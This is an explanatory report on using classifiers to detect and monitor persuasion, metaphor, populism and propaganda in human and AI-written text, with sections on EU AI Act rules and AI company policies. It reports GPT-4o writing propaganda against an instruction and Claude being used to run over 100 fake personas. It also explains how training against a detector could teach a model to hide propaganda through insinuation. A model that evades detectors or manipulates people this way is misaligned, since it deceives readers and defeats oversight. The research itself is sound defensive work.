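The separate detector that decides whether a whole article is propaganda carried over much better to the Llama articles. It had an F1 of 0.98 on held-out articles and matched the human labels on 183 of the 200 Llama articles. An article contains many clues, so the detector can miss several and still classify it correctly, whereas a sentence may contain only one.

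### Finding metaphors in Trump's speeches

Large language models can also look for single tactics in real political speech. In *Large language models prompt engineering as a method*, Meng, Li and Sun (2025) used ChatGPT-4 to find metaphors in four speeches that Donald Trump gave between July 2024 and March 2025, totaling about 28,000 words. They used a program to feed the speeches to the model in pieces of roughly 1,000 words. They prompted the model to describe the context, define metaphor, pick out metaphorical sentences, explain each choice and assign each metaphor to one of 13 sources of imagery, such as the human body, force or movement.

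The model flagged 138 sentences as metaphorical, and human experts agreed on 119 of them. Meng and colleagues call this 86.2 per cent accuracy, but it is precision, because it counts only the sentences that the model flagged. With so few sentences, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

Some of the mistakes are plain misreadings. The model labelled "a series of bold promises" as a spatial image and Iron Dome, the name of a missile defence system, as a figure of speech. Other mistakes depend on how metaphor is defined. The experts rejected a description of Washington as "a horrible killing field" because they considered it a simile. Charisma researchers use one label for metaphors and similes, so by their definition the model would have been right.

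Counting the metaphors the model missed is much harder. Meng and colleagues made a second count using corpus software and MIPVU, the word-by-word procedure for identifying metaphors, and found 145. They then compared the totals for each source of imagery. For movement, the second method found 32 metaphors and ChatGPT found 26. Meng and colleagues assumed that all 26 were among the 32, but the two lists could overlap much less. Under their assumption, ChatGPT found 116 of the 145 metaphors, so 80 per cent is the highest recall that these figures allow. The correlation of 0.987 between the two sets of totals has the same weakness, because two methods can find the same number of metaphors in different sentences.

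Even 145 is surprisingly low for that procedure. Steen and colleagues found that 13 per cent of words were metaphor-related, and at that rate these speeches would contain some 3,700. The difference shows that recall depends heavily on which metaphors the researchers count. Meng and colleagues list Trump's claim that he "brought taxes way down" as a false positive, but the word-by-word procedure would probably accept "down", because its literal meaning refers to physical height.

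To measure recall properly, coders would have to mark every metaphor in a random sample of passages before seeing the model's answers. Checking only the metaphors the model found wouldn't show them which ones it missed.

### Grading whole speeches for populism

Populist rhetoric presents politics as a moral struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. It overlaps with charismatic rhetoric because populist speakers often use contrast, moral conviction and the sentiment of the collective, but a speech can be charismatic without attacking an elite.

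Political scientists often measure populism by holistic grading, in which trained coders read a whole speech and score it from 0 (little or no populism) to 2 (strong populism throughout). In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this grading. They turned the coders' training course into a prompt of about 65,000 tokens, with definitions, a scoring guide and ten example speeches with scores and the reasoning behind them. The models then graded 12 speeches from Britain, Turkey and Montenegro, five times each.

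The table compares some of the models with the average human grade. Concordance resembles a correlation, but it also falls when a model's scores are consistently too high, too low or too close together.

| Model | Correlation | Concordance | Average error on the 0–2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
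| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The best models came close to the human graders, and one of them, Qwen3, is an open model that researchers can save and run again later. Llama 4 Scout did badly even though it was consistent, so consistency isn't evidence that a model's answers are right. Its five runs agreed well with one another (0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha), but agreement fell to 0.65 when Jung and colleagues included the human grades.

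Most models also compressed the scale, giving somewhat high scores to speeches near 0 and somewhat low ones to speeches near 2. Jung and colleagues describe such distortions with a straight line:

model score ≈ a + b × human score

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.8. A speech that deserves 0 gets 0.2, and one that deserves 2 gets 1.8. The correlation is still perfect and the ranking is correct, but every difference between two speeches is a fifth too small. A researcher who only wants to rank governors could ignore this, but one who wants to know how much a governor's rhetoric changed during a crisis would have to correct for it.

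There are two reasons to be careful with the high correlations. They depend mostly on separating a few populist Turkish speeches from the rest, because eight of the 12 speeches, those from Britain and Montenegro, scored close to zero. The speeches may also have been familiar to the models. The human grades come from a database that has been public since 2022, and GPT-5's training data extends to September 2024. A model could also recognise a well-known politician and grade the politician's reputation instead of the speech. Jung and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that large models may rely on what they already associate with a subject. Testing speeches given after the training data ends, with names and places removed, would reduce the risk that a model has seen the material before or recognises the speaker.

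Holistic grading suits tactics that span many sentences, such as stories and repetition. But a single score can't show which tactics a speaker used or where, so it could complement a sentence classifier but not replace it.

### Seven tests in order

A developer should finalize the classifier and its thresholds before starting these tests, because adjusting them after each result would turn the test data into training data.

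1. Run the classifier on human-written speeches in which coders have labelled every sentence, including the neutral ones. Estimating a recall of 80 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 examples of a tactic, or 3,000 sentences if the tactic occurs in 2 per cent of them. If the classifier flags many neutral sentences, it has not learned what the absence of a tactic looks like. If it misses tactics that the coders found obvious, it has probably learned only how ChatGPT expresses them.

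2. Give the original prompts to a model that wrote none of the training data, and have people confirm that each sentence contains the intended tactic. A lower score than on fresh ChatGPT sentences would show that the classifier depends on ChatGPT's phrasing. If it does well on the new model but badly on human speeches, it has learned features that machine-written rhetoric has in common.

3. Change the topic but keep the generator. A classifier trained on business goals could face goals for a hospital, a school and a football club. A drop would suggest that it treats words such as "market" and "product" as signs of ambition. Neutral business sentences, such as "Our market share was 12 per cent in March", test the same weakness from the other side.

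4. Edit sentences in pairs. "Before another autumn is out, every house in this town will stand behind the barrier" keeps the mayor's goal but drops the opening "By next October". "By next October the council will have filed its accounts" keeps the opening but drops the ambition. The classifier passes only if it flags the goal and ignores the accounts. Failing either half would show that it relies on wording that usually accompanies a goal. The test should also include subtle rewrites, but people must first decide whether the tactic is still there, because otherwise a correct "no" would count as a miss.

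5. Use whole passages that include quotations, a story told over several sentences and a repeated phrase. If the classifier does well on isolated sentences but poorly here, it needs more context, and the developer could try giving it neighbouring sentences or whole paragraphs. The developer should also plot its totals for each speech against the coders' totals. A slope well below 1 would show that it understates the differences between speeches.

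6. Report precision and recall for each tactic. Ambitious goals make up only 2.1 per cent of the test set that Saeid and colleagues used. If their classifier had missed every one of them, its accuracy would still have been about 96.8 per cent. A failure on one tactic would show that the developer should retrain or withdraw that label, even if the others work well.

7. Compare the classifier with people. Two coders should label the same sentences independently, so that the developer can calculate Cohen's kappa between the coders and between the classifier and each coder. If the coders reach 0.5 with each other and the classifier reaches only 0.3 with either of them, the classifier is at fault and better training data may help. If the coders themselves reach only 0.3, the definition of the tactic needs work first, because the classifier's score would depend too much on whose labels the developer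 used.

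## Using classifiers to monitor AI-generated persuasion

A classifier that passed all of these tests could label the tactics in far more text than people have time to read. How useful the labels are to a monitor (a person or program that screens text for unwanted persuasion) depends on what the monitor needs to find out.

### Four questions about one message

Suppose people in the mayor's town receive this message: "By next October every house in this town will stand behind the barrier. Reserve your household's place today for £50." A monitor could check four things about it.

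| Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|
| Does it contain a charismatic tactic? | The wording |
| Did a machine write it? | A hidden mark in the text, or the records of the company that runs the model |
| Are its claims true? | Outside facts, such as the building contract |
| Is its aim or effect harmful? | The sender's purpose, and what happens to the people who pay |

A tactic classifier can detect whether a message uses a charismatic tactic, but not whether a language model wrote it or whether it is fraudulent. If a message about a council scheme opens with an ambitious goal, the classifier will flag the goal whether a person or a model wrote it. A fraudster could remove the tactic by deleting the opening sentence, but the message would still be fraudulent. If the council does run the scheme, the message may be truthful and useful even if a model wrote all of it.

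A monitor should report the four answers separately, because combining them into a single "manipulation score" would hide which of them had raised it. Proof that a model wrote the message wouldn't show that it was false, and proof that the October date is impossible wouldn't show that anybody lost money.

### Why rare tactics produce so many wrong flags

Even an accurate classifier's flags can be unreliable when a tactic is uncommon. A hypothetical classifier screens 10,000 sentences, of which 500 (5 per cent) contain an ambitious goal. Its recall is 99 per cent, so it correctly flags 495 of those 500. Its false-positive rate is 2 per cent, so it also wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 sentences without a goal. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 495 out of 685, or 72 per cent.

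If the false-positive rate is 10 per cent, the number of wrong flags rises to 950 and precision falls to 34 per cent. About two in three flags are wrong, even though the classifier labels 90 per cent of all sentences correctly.

In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same hypothetical classifier does very differently on different kinds of text:

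| Share of sentences with the tactic | Precision, 2% false-positive rate | Precision, 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 72% | 34% |
| 39% | 97% | 86% |

The share in the bottom row is roughly the highest possible in the standard speech to the envelope stuffers, counting any of the nine tactics. A developer who tests a classifier on motivational speeches and then uses it to screen customer-service chats could see its precision fall sharply, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

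Checking a sentence for nine tactics separately makes wrong flags more common. If each check has a 2 per cent false-positive rate and the errors are independent, a neutral sentence has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong label (1 − 0.98⁹). If the false-positive rate is 10 per cent, the chance is 61 per cent.

A developer can reduce wrong flags by raising the probability threshold. Suppose a higher threshold lowers recall from 99 to 70 per cent and the false-positive rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent. In the original 10,000 sentences, the classifier finds 350 goals and wrongly flags 19 sentences. Its precision rises to 95 per cent, but it misses 150 goals.

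The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If p is the probability that a sentence contains the tactic, flagging it is worthwhile when

p > cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

The threshold for flagging text should be 0.90 if a wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.10 if a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong flag. Jose and colleagues used 0.90 for their propaganda classifiers. These thresholds are right only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the text the monitor is screening.

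### Scoring an account over time

Wrong flags matter less to a monitor who wants to know how often an account uses a tactic. Suppose the classifier with the 2 per cent false-positive rate processes 500 sentences from each of two accounts. It will flag about 34 sentences from an account that sets ambitious goals in 5 per cent of its sentences, and about 83 from one that does so in 15 per cent. The first count would rarely vary by more than 11 by chance, so the monitor can tell the accounts apart even though more than a quarter of the flags on the first account are wrong.

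The monitor can also correct for the expected errors:

true share = (share flagged − f) ÷ (r − f)

For the first account, 6.85 per cent of sentences get a flag, and the formula gives back the true 5 per cent.

This correction assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on every account. Suppose a preacher also sets goals in 5 per cent of sentences but often says "we shall" in passages that have nothing to do with goals, and the classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sentences that don't set goals. The corrected estimate of the preacher's share will then be 13 per cent. Processing more sermons will make this estimate more precise but won't remove the error.

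Comparing a preacher's sermons with their earlier ones removes most of this error, because the earlier sermons show the same habit. A sudden change in score is therefore more informative than a high score, though it may still have an innocent explanation, such as an election, a new speechwriter or a flood.

Detecting a campaign requires comparing accounts. If forty seemingly unconnected accounts all call the barrier a seat belt in the same week, the metaphor suggests a common source because it is distinctive. An identical spelling mistake would be equally good evidence.

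Low base rates cause the same problem when classifying accounts as when classifying sentences. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to a covert campaign, and a test catches 99 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent accounts, or 999. Only 9 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. A platform that suspended every flagged account would suspend about ten innocent accounts for each one in the campaign.

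### What mistakes cost, and who pays

The same classifier can be worth using for one purpose and harmful for another.

| Use | Cost of a wrong flag | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Research on political speech | A speaker appears more charismatic than they are | A speaker appears plainer than they are |
| Audit of a model before release | Reviewers waste time, or the developer trains harmless rhetoric out of the model | An unwanted habit reaches users |
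| Screening by a platform | An innocent person's post disappears or arrives late | A harmful post stays up |
| Warnings to readers | An honest writer looks devious | Readers trust a text that deserves more care |

Classifier errors do the least harm in research, because a study seldom depends on one label and nobody's post is removed because of it. Researchers can also label a sample by hand and use it to correct the totals, which they should do separately for different kinds of speakers. A classifier trained on business talks may misjudge politicians who learned to speak in a church or a trade union, and a published ranking would then be unfair to them as a group.

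Tactic classifiers are well suited to audits because the auditor controls the prompts and knows that a machine wrote the text. For example, an auditor can ask an old and a new version of a model the same thousand factual questions about flood defences. If the classifier flags 4 per cent of the old version's sentences and 9 per cent of the new version's, the new version is probably using more unrequested rhetoric, and reviewers can read a sample to check.

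Classifier errors and misuse would do the most harm on platforms, which screen huge numbers of posts and can delay or remove them. With 10 million sentences a day and the 2 per cent false-positive rate, the hypothetical classifier would produce 190,000 wrong flags daily. The 495,000 correct flags are a bigger problem, because nearly all of them would fall on people selling bicycles, asking for votes or encouraging a friend. If the platform also screened for moral conviction, a preacher who wrote "It is wrong to let our neighbours go hungry" would get a correct flag for an innocent sentence. A campaign post held for two days in the last week of an election loses most of its value, even if the platform then approves it. A fraudster who writes plainly would not be flagged. A more accurate classifier would still flag innocent persuasion and miss plainly written fraud, so platforms should never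 remove a post solely because it uses a tactic.

Warning labels can mislead readers. If a label such as "persuasive language" appears on every twentieth sentence, readers will probably learn to ignore it, and some may assume that unlabelled text is reliable. The label may also draw attention to the wrong thing. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models persuaded people mainly with large numbers of factual claims, some of them false, and a warning about metaphors would not help readers check those claims. A tool that readers open themselves would do less harm. It could point out a promise of a result by October that is made without evidence, and leave the reader to judge it.

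### The case for monitoring and the free-speech objection

The strongest reason to monitor models is their reach. A speechwriter serves a few clients, whereas one model may draft speeches, sermons and advertisements for millions of people. A small change in how often it uses persuasion tactics could alter much public language before anyone noticed, because each user sees only their own conversations. If developers published the number of tactics per thousand sentences for every new version, outsiders could spot such a change and ask about it. They could do this without first proving harm or accusing the developer of wrongdoing, just as a health agency can track how much salt is in bread.

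One objection to this monitoring is that charismatic tactics are an ordinary part of free speech, and often the main resource of people without money or political office. Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech is full of metaphor, repetition and moral conviction. A government or company that treats such features as warning signs has a reason to watch the most passionate speakers most closely. Speakers who know this may tone themselves down, so monitoring can harm free speech even if nobody removes a post.

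Screening only machine-written text doesn't fully answer the objection, because a person still decides to send the text. Someone campaigning in a second language who asks a model to make their message more stirring has chosen that message as freely as a politician who employs a speechwriter.

The objection is convincing against any system that penalises individuals for their style. It is weak against an audit of text generated from a developer's own test prompts, which involves no member of the public. Research on politicians' public speeches also seems acceptable, because citizens are entitled to examine what officials say. Running the same classifier on private messages would be much harder to justify, however good the research question.

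### What EU law asks

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to machine-written persuasion. Article 5 bans certain harmful manipulation, which corresponds to the fourth question about the message to the town. Article 50 requires disclosure that a machine produced a text, which corresponds to the second question.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on manipulation applies only if four conditions hold together:

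1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market or into service, or uses it.
2. The system employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect. They must noticeably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

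For the ban to apply, it must also be plausible that the technique leads to the behaviour and the behaviour leads to the harm. Nobody needs to have intended the harm, and the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

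The second condition covers different techniques from those a tactic classifier detects. The Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice, a chatbot that impersonates a relative, and messages that exploit one person's vulnerabilities. The Commission says the ban does not cover "lawful persuasion," including appeals to emotion, as long as people get accurate information and remain free to judge for themselves. The mayor's comparison of the barrier to a seat belt is therefore still allowed. Under *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

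The message asking for £50 would be a different matter if an AI system had sent it for a fraudster. It is deceptive, and people would pay because of the deception. Whether the harm is significant would depend on factors such as how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A £50 loss may be small for one household and serious for another, and the total across a town could be large.

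The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, thinks the threshold for the Article 5 ban is high and parts of it are very subjective. It also notes that using personal profiles to target political messages could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in the legal sense. Some of the political persuasion that worries people most may therefore be legal under Article 5, although data protection law and the rules for online platforms can still apply.

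Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output so that software can recognise it as machine-made. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Organisations that use such systems must also put a visible label on certain published texts about matters of public interest. Fines reach €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for companies to show that they comply.

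The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 exempt grammar correction, light polishing and translation from the marking rule, but not rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The mayor's draft therefore needs no mark if the mayor only asks a model to fix the commas, but it probably needs one if the mayor asks for a more charismatic version with a new story and a bolder goal.

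The visible label is a separate requirement with a wide exception. The town can publish the speech without one if a competent person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check is not enough. Private individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't have to label anything. Readers therefore can't infer from a missing label that a person wrote the text.

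A mark can help a monitor find machine-written text if it survives until the text reaches the reader. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and expects them to help the largest platforms assess risks to elections and public debate, as a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires. It also insists that a mark or label should not affect whether a text is judged illegal.

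### What AI companies measure

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a further incentive to study manipulation. An EU code of practice for such models lists four risks that providers must always assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The policy defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could become dangerous without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors"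 in high-stakes situations. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A commentary on that version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, dates it to April 2026 and objects that the policy still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

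Google DeepMind (2026) runs experiments with people to find out how manipulative a model is. Researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group has no contact with an AI model, one encounters a model with explicit steering, and one encounters a model without it. The researchers then measure attitudes again, observe what participants do when given a choice, and explain the experiment to them.

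They look at both efficacy (how well the manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model attempts it). Measuring propensity means deciding which of a model's messages count as manipulative attempts. This is the closest any of these policies comes to detecting tactics, but a manipulative attempt is not the same as a charismatic one, since a model could try to frighten someone out of seeking medical advice without using metaphors.

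By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google DeepMind's policy. It instead addresses persuasion through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse.

Such investigations depend on evidence other than rhetoric. In the same spring, Anthropic described an operation that used its model Claude to run more than 100 invented social media personas and decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. A tactic classifier could have labelled the comments, but it could not have shown that one operator was behind them. Neither EU law nor any of these company policies treats a metaphor, a contrast or an ambitious goal as a danger sign in itself.

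### Training models to produce less propaganda

Detectors can also help developers change a model. After GPT-4o wrote propaganda despite an instruction not to, Jose and colleagues tried to change the behaviour of Llama 3.1 by fine-tuning it. They assembled 1,000 pairs of articles, each with one article from a news site and one written by Llama, both arguing for the same thesis. Only one article in each pair was propaganda, which the model should learn to avoid.

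They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the preferred articles and makes the model more likely to produce text like them:

loss = −ln P(preferred)

Here P is the probability that the model gives to an article. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both articles. It rewards the model for widening the gap between them, compared with the model before training, whose probabilities are P₀:

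loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)) − ln(P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected))])

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and β controls how strongly the model reacts to the gap. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two ideas. It trains on the preferred article as SFT does and adds a penalty if the odds of the rejected article, P ÷ (1 − P), are too high in comparison:

loss = −ln P(preferred) − λ × ln σ(ln[odds(preferred) ÷ odds(rejected)])

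The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, the program averages the log-probabilities over an article's tokens, so long articles don't count as improbable merely because of their length.

The researchers then asked each version of the model to write propaganda on 250 new theses, using a prompt that had not been used in training.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
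|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

ORPO led to the fewest flagged articles and the lowest average number of techniques. After SFT or ORPO, requests for propaganda led to flagged articles about as rarely as requests for neutral text did before fine-tuning. DPO led to twice as many flagged articles as SFT, even though its articles used slightly fewer techniques on average.

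The experiment's weakness is that Jose and colleagues used the same detector to correct the labels of the news articles for training and to score the results. If the detector misses a kind of propaganda, the training data will contain examples of it labelled as acceptable, and the final score won't reflect the problem. The detector also flagged 80 of the 553 neutral articles that Llama wrote as the preferred articles in the pairs, and the researchers do not mention removing them.

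Two people read 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing which model had written them. One judged all 50 free of propaganda, and the other judged 49 free of it. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned to hide propaganda from the detector. But the sample is small, and even if a reader finds no propaganda in 50 articles, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. The readers also came from the same research group.

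The danger grows if a developer rewards a model directly for avoiding flags. Suppose a detector flags 90 of a model's 100 propaganda articles and misses 10 that work by insinuation. Training that rewards unflagged text can lead the model to write neutral articles or to use insinuation in all 100. In both cases the detector would flag nothing, so the training would appear to have succeeded. The second outcome is quite possible, because Modzelewski and colleagues found that models can make persuasion much harder to detect when simply asked to.

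A detector's false alarms can also do harm when the detector is used to train a model. A model trained to avoid flags like the one on the prayer for "our state" might learn to write colder messages of sympathy. Training a model to avoid the nine charismatic tactics would be worse, because it would penalise the health official's vaccination speech as much as the fraudster's promise.

A developer can guard against both problems by keeping a second detector, built from different data, out of the training and using it only for the final test. People should also read a sample of the articles that neither detector flagged, since any hidden propaganda would be among them. The developer should also check that the retrained model can still write ordinary pieces well, such as a eulogy, a fundraising letter and a speech in favor of a flood barrier.
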